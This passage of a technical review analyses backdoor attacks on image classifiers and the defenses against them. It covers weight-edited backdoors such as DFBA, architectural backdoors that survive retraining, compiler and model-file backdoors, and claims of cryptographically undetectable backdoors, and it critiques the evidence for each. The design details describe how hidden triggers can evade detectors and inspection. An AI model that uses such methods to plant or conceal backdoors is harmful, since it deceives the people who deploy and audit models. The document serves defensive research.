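Xu and colleagues ran a broader test, which covered DFBA and eleven learned backdoors in ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 but not Hong's attack. They tested four pruning defenses and five fine-tuning defenses on each model, mostly with the default settings of the published code. Fine-pruning and BTI-DBF(U) used 2,500 training images (5 percent of the total), CLP used none, and the other defenses used 500.

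Apart from fine-pruning, the pruning defenses don't simply look for inactive neurons:

- Adversarial Neuron Pruning, or ANP, adds noise to the neurons' weights, chosen to set off a hidden backdoor, and prunes the neurons that react to it. The DFBA path should be sensitive to such noise because it amplifies whatever enters it. A stray signal of 0.1 grows to 8.1 over four layers that each triple it.
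- CLP prunes channels by the channel Lipschitz bound. It deletes a channel if the bound exceeds μ + uσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the layer and the defender picks u. With a mean of 1.1, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, the limit is 1.7, and a path neuron with a bound of 3 has to go.
- Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, or RNP, makes the model unlearn the normal task and then restores the task with clean images. Backdoor neurons stay silent during this recovery because the normal task doesn't need them, which gives them away.

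The first fine-tuning defense is ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. FT-SAM replaces the usual optimizer with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly. Backdoor neurons tend to have large weight norms, which FT-SAM reduces. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) pushes the model away from its original state during fine-tuning, on the assumption that this separates the backdoor's features from the normal ones. The other two defenses, I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U), search for harmful changes to the input and train the model to resist them.

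The table gives the results in percent for DFBA and two learned backdoors, BadNets and Blend. BadNets uses a 3×3-pixel patch as its trigger, and Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image.

| Defense | BadNets, attack success | BadNets, clean accuracy | Blend, attack success | DFBA, attack success | DFBA, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93.13 | 100 | 100 | 88.99 |
| Fine-pruning | 71.71 | 92.42 | 99.99 | 0.03 | 86.85 |
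| ANP | 1.06 | 91.60 | 0.33 | 9.55 | 88.96 |
| CLP | 49.02 | 88.99 | 0.54 | 9.57 | 88.96 |
| RNP | 13.82 | 84.04 | 57.98 | 0.90 | 88.96 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.96 | 91.07 | 99.61 | 10.10 | 86.68 |
| FT-SAM | 2.84 | 92.01 | 1.73 | 5.24 | 86.03 |
| I-BAU | 76.02 | 92.60 | 8.84 | 100 | 85.48 |
| FST | 13.10 | 92.40 | 100 | 57.62 | 82.76 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 13.12 | 91.26 | 100 | 100 | 84.49 |

All four pruning defenses defeated DFBA. Fine-pruning, the weakest of them against learned backdoors, reduced DFBA's success rate to 0.03 percent. Three of DFBA's rates are close to 10 percent, but the backdoor may have been completely removed in these cases too, because a model without a backdoor would score roughly 10 percent if the count included images that already belong to the target class.

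Pruning also had little effect on the DFBA model's clean accuracy, which ANP, CLP and RNP each lowered by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 images in 10,000. Against BadNets, CLP lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points and RNP by 9.1. This difference is consistent with how DFBA works. Its backdoor path is separate from the normal task, so pruning can remove it without harming that task, while a learned backdoor shares more of the network with the task.

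Xu and colleagues used the real trigger to find the neurons that react most to it. Pruning these neurons removed ten of the existing attacks while clean accuracy stayed high. Ordinary pruning defenses often failed because, without the trigger, they picked the wrong neurons or had to prune too many.

DFBA survived fine-tuning better than BadNets did, but survived pruning worse. Its success rate averaged 55 percent over the five fine-tuning defenses and 5 percent over the four pruning defenses, while BadNets averaged 30 percent after fine-tuning and 34 percent after pruning. Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning generally works better because it can update every neuron, while pruning changes only a few. In their results, fine-tuning did better on average against seven of the eleven learned backdoors, and pruning did better against the other four. No learned backdoor comes near DFBA's gap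 of 50 points in favor of pruning, which is strong evidence that DFBA's resistance to fine-tuning and its weakness to pruning have the same source.

The learned backdoors vary too much for BadNets to represent them all. WaNet kept at most 5 percent of its success after each of the nine defenses. Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger uses features of the target class, averaged 85 percent after pruning and 64 percent after fine-tuning. It was harder to remove than DFBA with either kind of defense, although it is planted through poisoned data alone.

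FT-SAM was the only defense that worked on all twelve attacks. It held every attack's success rate to 24 percent or less, and clean accuracy stayed above 90 percent except with DFBA, where it was low from the start. Grond, which Xu and colleagues designed with such defenses in mind, kept a success rate of at least 77 percent.

FT-SAM was less effective on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes with a newer type of network, where three learned backdoors kept between 76 and 99 percent of their success. Xu and colleagues had shortened the training for this test because the default settings cut clean accuracy to 46.5 percent. They didn't test DFBA on these images.

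### The claim that DFBA can't be removed

Cao and colleagues also describe DFBA as provably unremovable by several defenses. The proof concerns fine-tuning on clean images and assumes that no image in the fine-tuning set activates the path and that neurons outside the path do not influence its output. If both assumptions hold, every gradient on the path is zero, so its weights do not change. This extends the argument about silent neurons to a chain of them.

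The proof doesn't cover pruning, so the success of the four pruning defenses doesn't contradict it. Besides the version of their attack against fine-pruning, Cao and colleagues built one against CLP that leaves most of the amplification to the last layer, which CLP doesn't prune. Both kept a high success rate on MNIST. The drawback of the second is that detectors such as DFBScanner look for unusual weights in the last layer.

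The proof does not hold for the version designed to resist fine-pruning, because clean images activate that version's path and their gradients can change it. Cao and colleagues report that this version still succeeded 100 percent of the time after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, after I-BAU and after CLP. However, the experiment used MNIST and does not guarantee the same result on larger networks.

Ordinary fine-tuning left DFBA's success rate high in one study but reduced it to 10.10 percent in the other. The amount of clean data can't explain the difference, because fine-tuning failed with 60,000 images and succeeded with 500.

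The assumption about clean images seems to hold in both cases. Cao and colleagues found that none of the 10,000 clean test images activated the path in their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. In Xu and colleagues' model, CLP disabled the backdoor and changed clean accuracy by only 0.03 points, so clean images can hardly have used the path.

The assumption that the path is independent of other neurons is easier to doubt. In the small MNIST network, the path is one neuron that takes input from a few pixels. A ResNet-18 has shortcut connections, which carry a signal past some layers and add it back later, so a channel on the path could receive input from outside the path unless the attacker has blocked every shortcut. It also has batch normalization, which rescales each channel using its average and spread over recent images. Fine-tuning usually updates these two numbers directly from the clean images,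 without any gradient, so the path's signal could change even though its weights do not.

Weight decay might also weaken a backdoor, because many training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step, whether or not they receive a gradient. The proof doesn't cover this, since it considers only the loss on the images. But the effect is probably too small to remove the backdoor. Xu and colleagues trained their backdoored models with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005. At those values, a weight loses about 0.5 percent in 1,000 steps, and a signal that passes through 18 such weights would still have about 91 percent of its strength.

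None of these explanations is complete, because I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U) also retrain the model and left DFBA at 100 percent. The outcome must depend on details such as the step size, the number of epochs or the treatment of batch normalization. I-BAU also failed in the MNIST tests, where it lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network from 99.01 to 93.05 percent without weakening the backdoor. Comparing the path's weights before and after ordinary fine-tuning could narrow down the cause. If they haven't changed, the proof is right about the weights, and the backdoor failed for some other reason.

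The two teams may also have tested different models. Cao and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 91.33 percent for DFBA in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 points below the original network. Xu and colleagues measured 88.99 percent for DFBA, compared with 94.76 percent for a clean model and 92.74 to 95.23 percent for models with the eleven learned backdoors. Either the DFBA model started from a weaker network or the insertion did more damage than usual. Removing the backdoor path didn't restore the accuracy, so accidental activations of the backdoor were not the cause. A user who expected about 94 percent could have rejected this model before trying any defense.

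## Backdoors built into the architecture

Fine-tuning and pruning change or delete weights, so they can't remove a backdoor that doesn't use weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes such a backdoor, built from ordinary network operations. The attacker changes only the code that lists the model's operations and how they connect. The backdoor can remain even if a user discards the attacker's weights and trains the model from scratch on clean data.

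### A path without weights

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain the design using AlexNet, an early convolutional network. A pooling layer between AlexNet's convolutional and fully connected layers shrinks each channel by averaging neighboring values. They replaced this layer with one that also receives the original image and checks it for the trigger, a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels. The check uses only fixed operations, such as exponentials and averages. The new layer adds almost nothing to the normal result unless the trigger is present, in which case it adds a very large number that obscures the features the rest of the network needs.

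An earlier version of the detector was designed to detect a white square, but it also responded to other white areas. The checkerboard detector instead computes one score for white pixels and another for black pixels in each small region, then multiplies the two. For example, if a white region scores 100 for white and 0 for black, and a checkerboard scores 50 for each, the products are 0 and 2,500, so only the checkerboard produces a strong signal.

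The researchers list three requirements for a backdoor of this kind:

- It needs a direct path from the input to the output. After an image has passed through layers with unknown weights, the attacker can't predict what the trigger looks like. Any trainable weights between the detector and the output could also learn to cancel the signal, for example by computing the same function and subtracting it. The AlexNet design gets away with having such weights because the detector rarely reacts to clean images, which leaves training little to correct.
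- The detector has to work whatever the weights are.
- To target a particular class, the structure must treat that class differently from the others. A normal output layer treats all classes alike, so the attacker can't know which class a disturbance will favor after training.

The basic design doesn't meet the last requirement, so it has no target class. When the trigger is present, a trained model tends to give every image the same label, but which label depends on how training went. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, the researchers also built a targeted backdoor by sending the signal to a single output neuron. This backdoor produced the chosen class every time after retraining from scratch, but they note that the unusual output layer is much easier to spot.

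### Retraining from scratch

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with data poisoning and with their own version of Hong and colleagues' handcrafted attack. All three attacks used the checkerboard trigger. The architectural backdoor has no target class, so their metric was the drop in accuracy caused by the trigger, not the attack success rate. The table shows the best of 50 models for each attack on CIFAR-10, before any defense.

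| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Learned | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10 percent, so the learned and architectural backdoors were about as damaging as they could be.

The researchers then trained backdoored models on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The learned backdoor faded slowly, the handcrafted one disappeared after one epoch, and the architectural one remained. In tests by Hong and colleagues, however, handcrafted backdoors survived five epochs almost intact. Fine-tuning on a different dataset probably changes a network more than extra training on the same task, and their copy of the handcrafted attack was weaker to begin with. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that handcrafted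 backdoors fade faster than learned ones.

In the hardest test, the researchers backdoored VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that all three attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. They then reset all the weights and trained the networks to recognize the faces of 12 celebrities, repeating this 50 times per attack. The trigger had no more effect on models with learned or handcrafted backdoors than on clean models. In models with architectural backdoors, it cut accuracy by a factor of about eight, to the level of random guessing. One of these models labeled every face that carried the trigger as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on faces without the trigger.

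The other two attacks were certain to fail, because resetting the weights erases anything stored in them. However, a learned backdoor would return if the user retrained on the same poisoned dataset.

### Identical weights

The checkerboard detector could recognize only one pattern and sometimes responded weakly to clean images. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed both limitations in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* by building logic gates out of standard operations without trainable parameters. Since these gates can be combined into any logical condition, an attacker can build a detector for any trigger.

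They also give a simple proof that retraining can't remove such a backdoor. Let f(x) be the network's output and let d(x) be a detector that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model computes

f*(x) = f(x) · (1 − d(x))

The network outputs f(x) when the trigger is absent and all zeros when it is present, whatever weights f has. Multiplying by zero also blocks the gradient, so the network would learn nothing even from training on correctly labeled images that contain the trigger.

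Langford and colleagues describe twelve types of architectural backdoor. They differ in whether the detector contains fixed constants, whether the attack has a target class, and whether the detector's signal travels through the normal computation, separately from it, or partly both. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all twelve succeeded every time and did not affect accuracy on clean inputs.

Clean and backdoored models trained from the same random seed ended up with bit-for-bit identical weights. A perfect trigger detector never activates during clean training, so every update is the same as in an ordinary network. A statistic or trained backdoor detector based only on the weights therefore can't tell the two models apart.

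The extra operations still take time to run. Eleven of the twelve types slowed the model by 3.5 to 8 percent, while the twelfth made it more than a hundred times slower. A slowdown of a few percent could reveal a backdoor to someone who knows exactly how fast the clean model runs on the same hardware, but most users wouldn't notice it.

### Searching for the trigger

Pruning also has little to remove, because the backdoor's path contains no ordinary neurons or filters. Bober-Irizar and colleagues report that their backdoor survives fine-pruning. Trigger reconstruction is more promising because the trigger still changes the model's behavior, but success depends on the detector.

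The exponentials in the checkerboard detector change smoothly, so an image slightly closer to the trigger produces a slightly stronger signal, which a gradient-based search can follow. Neural Cleanse might therefore find this backdoor, especially because a nine-pixel pattern sends nearly all images to one class. Bober-Irizar and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect two other defenses, Februus and SentiNet, to defeat their attack because it relies on a small patch.

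Logic gates are harder to search. The gates in one of Langford's examples use a function that jumps between fixed values and is flat everywhere else, so a gradient-based search stalls as it does with a silent neuron. A defender also can't avoid this by starting from an image that partly activates the detector, because no such image exists.

Childress and colleagues discuss DeBackdoor, a method that needs no gradients because it tries candidate triggers and measures how often they work. It then refines the candidates that partly succeed. If a backdoor's detector reacts only to the complete trigger, no candidate partly succeeds, so DeBackdoor would probably have to guess the whole pattern at once. Formal verification could in principle prove that no input close to a clean image activates a hidden branch, but Childress and colleagues say the tools run out of time or become too imprecise for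 networks with more than about 10 million parameters. A conspicuous trigger might also lie outside the range of inputs that the proof covers.

### Reading the graph

A model's computational graph shows its operations and the connections between them. A defender can search this graph for the features that an architectural backdoor needs to survive retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from the input to the output. They also suggest computing the range of values each component can produce, since a component whose output always stays within the same fixed bounds may be a detector.

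Langford and colleagues conclude that the detector must read data whose meaning the attacker knows without knowing the weights. This includes the raw input, the final output and the features from any layers whose weights stay fixed. A defender can trace where data from these few sources goes instead of examining the whole network. The requirement is broader than the rule about direct connections because one of Langford's backdoors has no separate connection to the input. Its detector reads the model's own output and activates when an image seems to share features with three particular classes.

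A defender could also ban long chains of operations without trainable parameters, but would need a list of exceptions because some legitimate components contain such chains. Banning specific gates wouldn't work, because Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a single type of gate from four operations.

How the defender displays the graph also matters. The visualization tool torchviz shows only components with parameters, which leaves out most architectural backdoors. A complete graph can still be confusing because clean models also contain odd-looking branches. Langford and colleagues say that part of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor.

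*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) describes a design that may be even harder to recognize. The design has no hand-built detector, and a separate program generates a different trigger for each image. Childress and colleagues explain that the attacker manipulates an automated search for good architectures so that it selects a vulnerable one. The result may be irregular, but so are many architectures from searches that no one has manipulated. This kind of backdoor is less certain to persist. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried a similar search, the backdoors were weak and disappeared within a few epochs of fine-tuning.

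A check can be more reliable when it looks for one precisely defined fault. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) presents backdoors that let one user steal or change another user's results when a server processes their requests together. Childress and colleagues report that a tool that traces whether one request can influence another found leaks in 269 of 1,680 model graphs. A misused standard operation caused these leaks, so a real fault in the graph doesn't prove that someone attacked the model.

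### Whether people notice the added code

Most of Langford's backdoors needed only 6 to 22 extra lines of code. To test whether people would notice them, the researchers recruited 11 computer science students, five of them PhD candidates. Participants preferred the backdoored model to a clean one in 12 of 36 comparisons. But the two models in each comparison had different architectures, and participants mostly chose based on simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

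The researchers then warned the participants about backdoors and gave them two minutes per model. The participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 attempts (37 percent), based on the results for individual models, though the paper's text gives the number as 10. They also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 clean models. Among the backdoored models examined more than once, success ranged from four of five attempts to one of eight. The lowest rate was for the model whose detector reads its own output. The researchers call these results anecdotal because the study was so small. Two minutes is also far less than a security review would take.

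*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a similar outcome. In its study, 14 participants compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process both images and text. Eight preferred the backdoored code for one model, and ten preferred it for the other. After a warning, only one participant found a backdoor, and only in one of the models. The preferences are more informative than in the earlier study because both versions of the code implemented the same model.

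Langford and colleagues also asked two chatbots to review the six backdoored models from their study. Bard found about half of the backdoors when asked a simple question, while ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, missed nearly all of them. They ran this test in January 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can find.

### Replacing the definition

A user who finds a suspicious branch can delete it, but an attacker may have added others. Replacing the whole architecture definition with one from a trusted source is safer. If the trigger detector was perfect and had no parameters, the user can keep the trained weights, because they are the same as those of a model trained without the branch and fit the standard definition. Replacing the definition removes only the architectural backdoor, so the weights could still contain another one.

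Finding a trusted definition of the architecture to compare against may take some care. Langford and colleagues point out that popular versions of ResNet-18 differ from the original and from one another, so a comparison will often find harmless differences.

If no replacement is available, the user can put trainable layers before and after the model. These layers change the image before it reaches the detector, so the attacker no longer knows which pattern will activate it. Langford and colleagues say this disrupts their backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but elsewhere in the paper they say it only partially disables them. The detector remains inside the model, and some unknown input could still activate it.

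An architectural backdoor survives retraining from scratch on clean data and leaves the weights normal, but it requires operations that a standard model doesn't have. A backdoor made by editing weights, such as Cao and colleagues' DFBA, which takes over one neuron per layer, has the same computational graph as a clean network, but retraining from scratch on clean data erases it.

### Compilers and model files

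Checking a model's definition can miss a backdoor added during compilation. A compiler translates the definition into instructions for a particular device, usually through an intermediate graph. In the ImpNet attack, a malicious compiler adds a trigger detector to this graph. The source code and trained weights are clean, so neither code review nor weight analysis would reveal the backdoor.

An attacker can also edit a finished model file. The ONNX format, for example, stores a model's graph so that different programs can run it. ShadowLogic, a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, hides a backdoor in such a graph after training, so a user who examines only the original code would miss it.

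Comparing the final graph with a trusted reference can expose both attacks. But compilers routinely merge and rearrange operations to make models faster, so even a clean graph will differ from its source, and the defender has to work out which changes are legitimate. Rebuilding the model doesn't help if the compiler is malicious, because it will insert the backdoor again. Childress and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces the same file. Independent parties can build the model and check that their files match, which exposes a compromised compiler as long as they don't all use it.

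It is unclear how common these backdoors are in practice. Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues. Most of these were apparently not architectural backdoors, since Childress and colleagues report only 57 suspect ONNX graphs. They call some of Protect AI's findings the first confirmed cases, but also say no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the hidden branches. The findings are therefore better evidence of suspicious structures in public models than of working backdoors.

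## Weight edits with proofs of undetectability

An architectural backdoor needs extra operations that a defender can look for. Other researchers have tried to hide a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary architecture and to prove that no practical test can find it. An experiment with Neural Cleanse or DFBScanner tests an attack against only that detector. A proof would also cover future detectors, if its assumptions hold for the model.

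### What "undetectable" means

These proofs use a standard from cryptography called computational indistinguishability. Suppose a referee flips a coin and hands a defender either a clean model or a backdoored one. The defender knows how the attack works, but not which random numbers the attacker used, and has to guess which kind of model it is. The defender's advantage is

advantage = |share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean models flagged|

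A detector that flags 60 percent of the backdoored models and 55 percent of the clean ones has an advantage of 0.05. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1.

The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient detector's advantage shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which excludes trying every combination of weights. Cryptographers usually require the advantage to shrink extremely fast, but the proofs about neural network weights based on sparse PCA, a statistical problem explained below, don't specify a rate.

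The definition doesn't specify where the clean models come from. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir use the models produced by the training algorithm that the user asked for. They distinguish white-box undetectability, where the detector can read the entire model, from black-box undetectability, where it can only query the model.

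### A backdoor that only resists queries

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a circuit that treats one part of the model's input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the output. In an example with a bank's loan classifier, the attacker hides the signature in small details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

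Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ would mean forging a signature, so no efficient search that uses only queries can reconstruct a trigger. Seeing some working triggers doesn't help, because a signature on one message isn't valid for another. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this backdoor can survive further gradient descent.

But a defender who downloads the model can read its weights and see the circuit that checks signatures. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes this circuit as easy to discover by inspection. Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights requires a different kind of secret.

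### A hidden direction

That secret can be a direction in which the weights vary slightly too much. Finding it is an instance of sparse PCA, short for sparse principal component analysis. A defender receives t samples, each a list of d numbers, and has to decide between two explanations. Either all the numbers are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, or each sample has the form

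y = z + √θ · u · v

where z is a list of such independent numbers, u is one more random number of the same kind, and v is a fixed secret direction of length 1. The variance along v is then 1 + θ instead of 1. The direction is sparse, which means that only k of its d entries differ from zero.

Researchers believe the problem is hard if k is at most about √d, which is about 22 for d = 512, and θ is much smaller than k√(log d / t).

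Suppose k is 22, t is 100 and θ is 2, which is below the bound of about 5.5. If the nonzero entries of v all have the same size, each of the 22 affected coordinates has a variance of 1.09. Variance estimates from 100 samples are typically off by 0.14, so no single coordinate stands out. Any two affected coordinates have a correlation of about 0.08, but unrelated coordinates often show a correlation of 0.1 by chance. Given enough samples and unlimited time, someone could check every set of 22 coordinates for excess variance, but there are about 2 × 10^38 such sets.

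Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. The belief that it is impossible is based on the planted clique problem, which is to determine whether a large random graph contains a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to one another. No one knows an efficient way to do this when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes, and a fast test for hard cases of sparse PCA would provide one.

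### Random networks

Goldwasser and colleagues use sparse PCA to hide a backdoor in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The network chooses between two classes by comparing the neurons' combined activations with a threshold. An honest trainer draws each neuron's incoming weights at random from a normal distribution and never changes them. The attacker instead draws them with extra variance along a secret sparse direction v. Each neuron's weights are one sample in the sparse PCA problem, so a detector that could tell honest and backdoored networks apart would also solve that problem.

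To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of v to the input. Suppose θ is 2 and the original input has length 1 and no component along v. The average activation after the ReLU is then 0.40 in both networks. When the attacker adds v, the sum entering each neuron has a variance of 2 in the clean network, and the average activation rises to 0.56. In the backdoored network, the variance is 4 and the average rises to 0.80. With a threshold of 0.7, only the backdoored network's output changes.

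The second white-box construction is for Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the input through random wave functions and trains only the layer after them. Its proof relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both constructions remain undetectable even if the attacker reveals the random numbers and the defender has the training data, because the manipulated numbers themselves look random.

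These results are strong, but they concern unusual networks. In an ordinary image classifier, gradient descent changes the weights in every layer, so their final distribution is unknown. According to Eggen and colleagues, no later peer-reviewed work has optimized the ReLU construction, and its practical usefulness remains unverified.

### Sparse edits under a layer of noise

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, published in May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues try to bring the proof to pretrained classifiers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, leaves the encoder unchanged and edits the fully connected layers that follow it. Let w be the original incoming weights of one neuron in such a layer. The attack replaces them with

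w + η + ξs

where η is independent random noise on every weight, s is a secret direction that all the edited neurons in the layer share, and ξ is a random number that differs from neuron to neuron.

The attacker also optimizes a faint pattern across the whole image so that the encoder's output moves along s. Each edited neuron then receives an extra input proportional to its ξ. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target class, so that class's logit rises most. The noise η serves only to turn the search for s into a sparse PCA problem.

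Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, SVHN and German traffic signs, with ten random seeds each. They fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on a clean set about 1 percent the size of the training set.

| Dataset and network | Original clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
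|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | Over 99% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs, ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
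| Traffic signs, ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The paper's introduction gives accuracy losses of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but in the results table the losses range from 0.2 to 8.5 points on CIFAR-10, and the ResNet-18 for SVHN lost 9.1. On traffic signs, the attack success rate varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points, although an attacker could try several directions and keep the best.

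The accuracy losses probably occur because the attack also moves clean images slightly along s. It would not affect clean images if their features had no component in that direction. In the vision transformers, this component averaged 11 to 18 percent of the features' total length, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. In the ResNet-18 models, it averaged 27 to 31 percent, and accuracy fell by at least 7 points.

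Fine-tuning removed the backdoor almost completely in two of the nine cases and left it practically intact in three. The user can't tell these cases apart, because clean accuracy recovers quickly either way. The ConvNet for CIFAR-10 regained 5 of the 6 points of clean accuracy it had lost after one epoch, while its backdoor kept working.

### How well the detectors did

In each of the nine settings, Choudhary and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on ten backdoored models and ten clean models with added noise. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 overall.

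They compare this with a value of 0 for random guessing, but random guessing rarely scores exactly 0 on so few models. The advantage is an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction raise it above 0. A detector that flagged 30 percent of all models at random would average about 0.16 in this test. Neural Cleanse therefore did no better than chance. UNICORN may have detected a real difference in some cases, since it flagged five of the ten backdoored transformers for traffic signs and none of the clean ones.

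FeatureRE flagged all the models or none in eight of the nine settings. A detector that flags every clean ConvNet isn't working on that network, so its failure there is little evidence about the backdoor. The test also included no poisoned models with learned backdoors, so it didn't show whether the detectors could find any backdoor in these networks.

All three methods reconstruct triggers. A more relevant test would use detectors such as DFBScanner and HTell, which check the final layers for a favored class, because the attack edits those layers and gives the target class the largest coefficient.

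### The clean model in the proof

The theorem for Sparse Backdoor compares two versions of the same pretrained model, one with the noise η and the hidden direction s, and the other with only the noise. Choudhary and colleagues call the collection of models with only the noise the clean reference distribution. They need it because the proof requires a formula for the distribution of clean weights, and nobody has one for the weights that ordinary training produces.

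The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that looks for the noise. Suppose a repository contains 1,000 ordinary models and 10 with Sparse Backdoor. A detector that recognizes the noise would flag all 10 and none of the others. Its advantage in the theorem's game would still be zero, because it would flag every model in that game, with or without the backdoor.

The researchers reply that such a detector would be unsound. If two models give the same label to every input, either both have a backdoor or neither does, so a sound detector must accept both or reject both. The noise barely affects the original model's predictions, so a sound detector must accept the noised model too. If no efficient detector can tell the noised model from the backdoored one, a sound, efficient detector must also accept the backdoored one.

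This reply is convincing if the detector has to be right about every possible model, but a repository doesn't need to meet that standard. It can reject harmless models with suspicious noise as long as few honest suppliers upload them, and it can ask those suppliers for an unmodified copy. If 500 of the 1,000 honest models had similar noise, for example because suppliers added it to protect their training data, the same detector would raise 500 false alarms and be useless. Eggen and colleagues make the related criticism that the noised weights no longer come from a naturally occurring distribution.

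Someone with the original file can see the noise by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Without that file, the noise may be hard to notice, because it is small and trained weights already look irregular. In the ResNet-18 for SVHN, the highest logit was on average 6.6 above the second highest, and the noise changed every logit by about 0.2 or less on 99 percent of the test images. The experiments compared backdoored models only with noised ones, so they didn't test whether a detector could tell a noised model from the original.

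The claim that the noise leaves the model's function unchanged is also only approximately true. The proof assumes a sufficient gap between the top two logits, and not every image has one. The noised model agreed with the original on between 97.17 and 99.97 percent of test images, depending on the network and dataset. This assumption covers ordinary images and not images with a trigger, but in the experiments the attacker's trigger worked about as often on the noised models as on the originals.

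### From infinite width to 512 weights

The theorem is asymptotic. It describes the limit as layers grow wider, so it gives no guarantee for a layer of any particular size. It requires θ, the strength of the hidden direction relative to the noise, to become vanishingly small compared with k√(log d / t), where t is now the number of edited neurons. The theorem can still be a useful guide if the real values are well below this bound.

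They are far above it. The last layer of the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 10 neurons with 512 incoming weights each, so the bound is

22 × √(6.24 / 10) ≈ 17

Choudhary and colleagues report that θ was between 419 and 1,164 times k in their ResNet-18 models, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600. This is 500 to 1,500 times the bound. In the other two networks, θ was at least 270 times the bound.

They argue that the values are compatible with the theorem because the ratio of θ to k didn't increase with the width of the layer. Three network designs are too few to show how the ratio behaves as the width goes to infinity. Even if the ratio stayed constant, with 10 edited neurons and a ratio of 419, the bound would reach θ only if the layer's width were a number with more than 760,000 digits.

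At the reported strengths, a simple test should separate the two kinds of model in the theorem. The theorem allows the defender to know the original weights, and subtracting them gives a list of 512 changes for each edited neuron. If the changes are only noise, any two lists are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. If θ is 9,200, most of each change lies along s, and the cosine is typically about 0.95 or −0.95. Computing these cosines takes a fraction of a second. A defender without the original weights can't run this test and would have to distinguish s from the structure that training left in the layer.

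A defender can also test clean accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor has to preserve accuracy, since anyone can measure it. The noised ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 averaged 86.8 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3 percent with a standard deviation of 4.3. If these accuracies are roughly normally distributed, flagging every model below 85 percent would give a defender an advantage of about 0.9. The same test would work poorly on the transformers for CIFAR-10, where the accuracies differed by only 0.2 points.

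The tested models don't satisfy the theorem's condition on θ, so neither test refutes the theorem, and the experiments aren't examples of provably undetectable backdoors. A weaker hidden direction would satisfy the condition, but it would also carry a weaker signal from the trigger, and the attacker can't add much more noise to compensate without changing the model's predictions. It is unclear whether any setting for these networks gives both a working attack and a θ well below 17.

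The direction s is also less random than in the original problem. In all the experiments, the attacker derived s from the encoder's response to an optimized trigger. A defender has the same encoder and could repeat the optimization to narrow the search. Choudhary and colleagues answer that different starting points lead to different directions, but this is an expectation about the optimization and does not follow from the hardness of sparse PCA.

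### A direction the network already has

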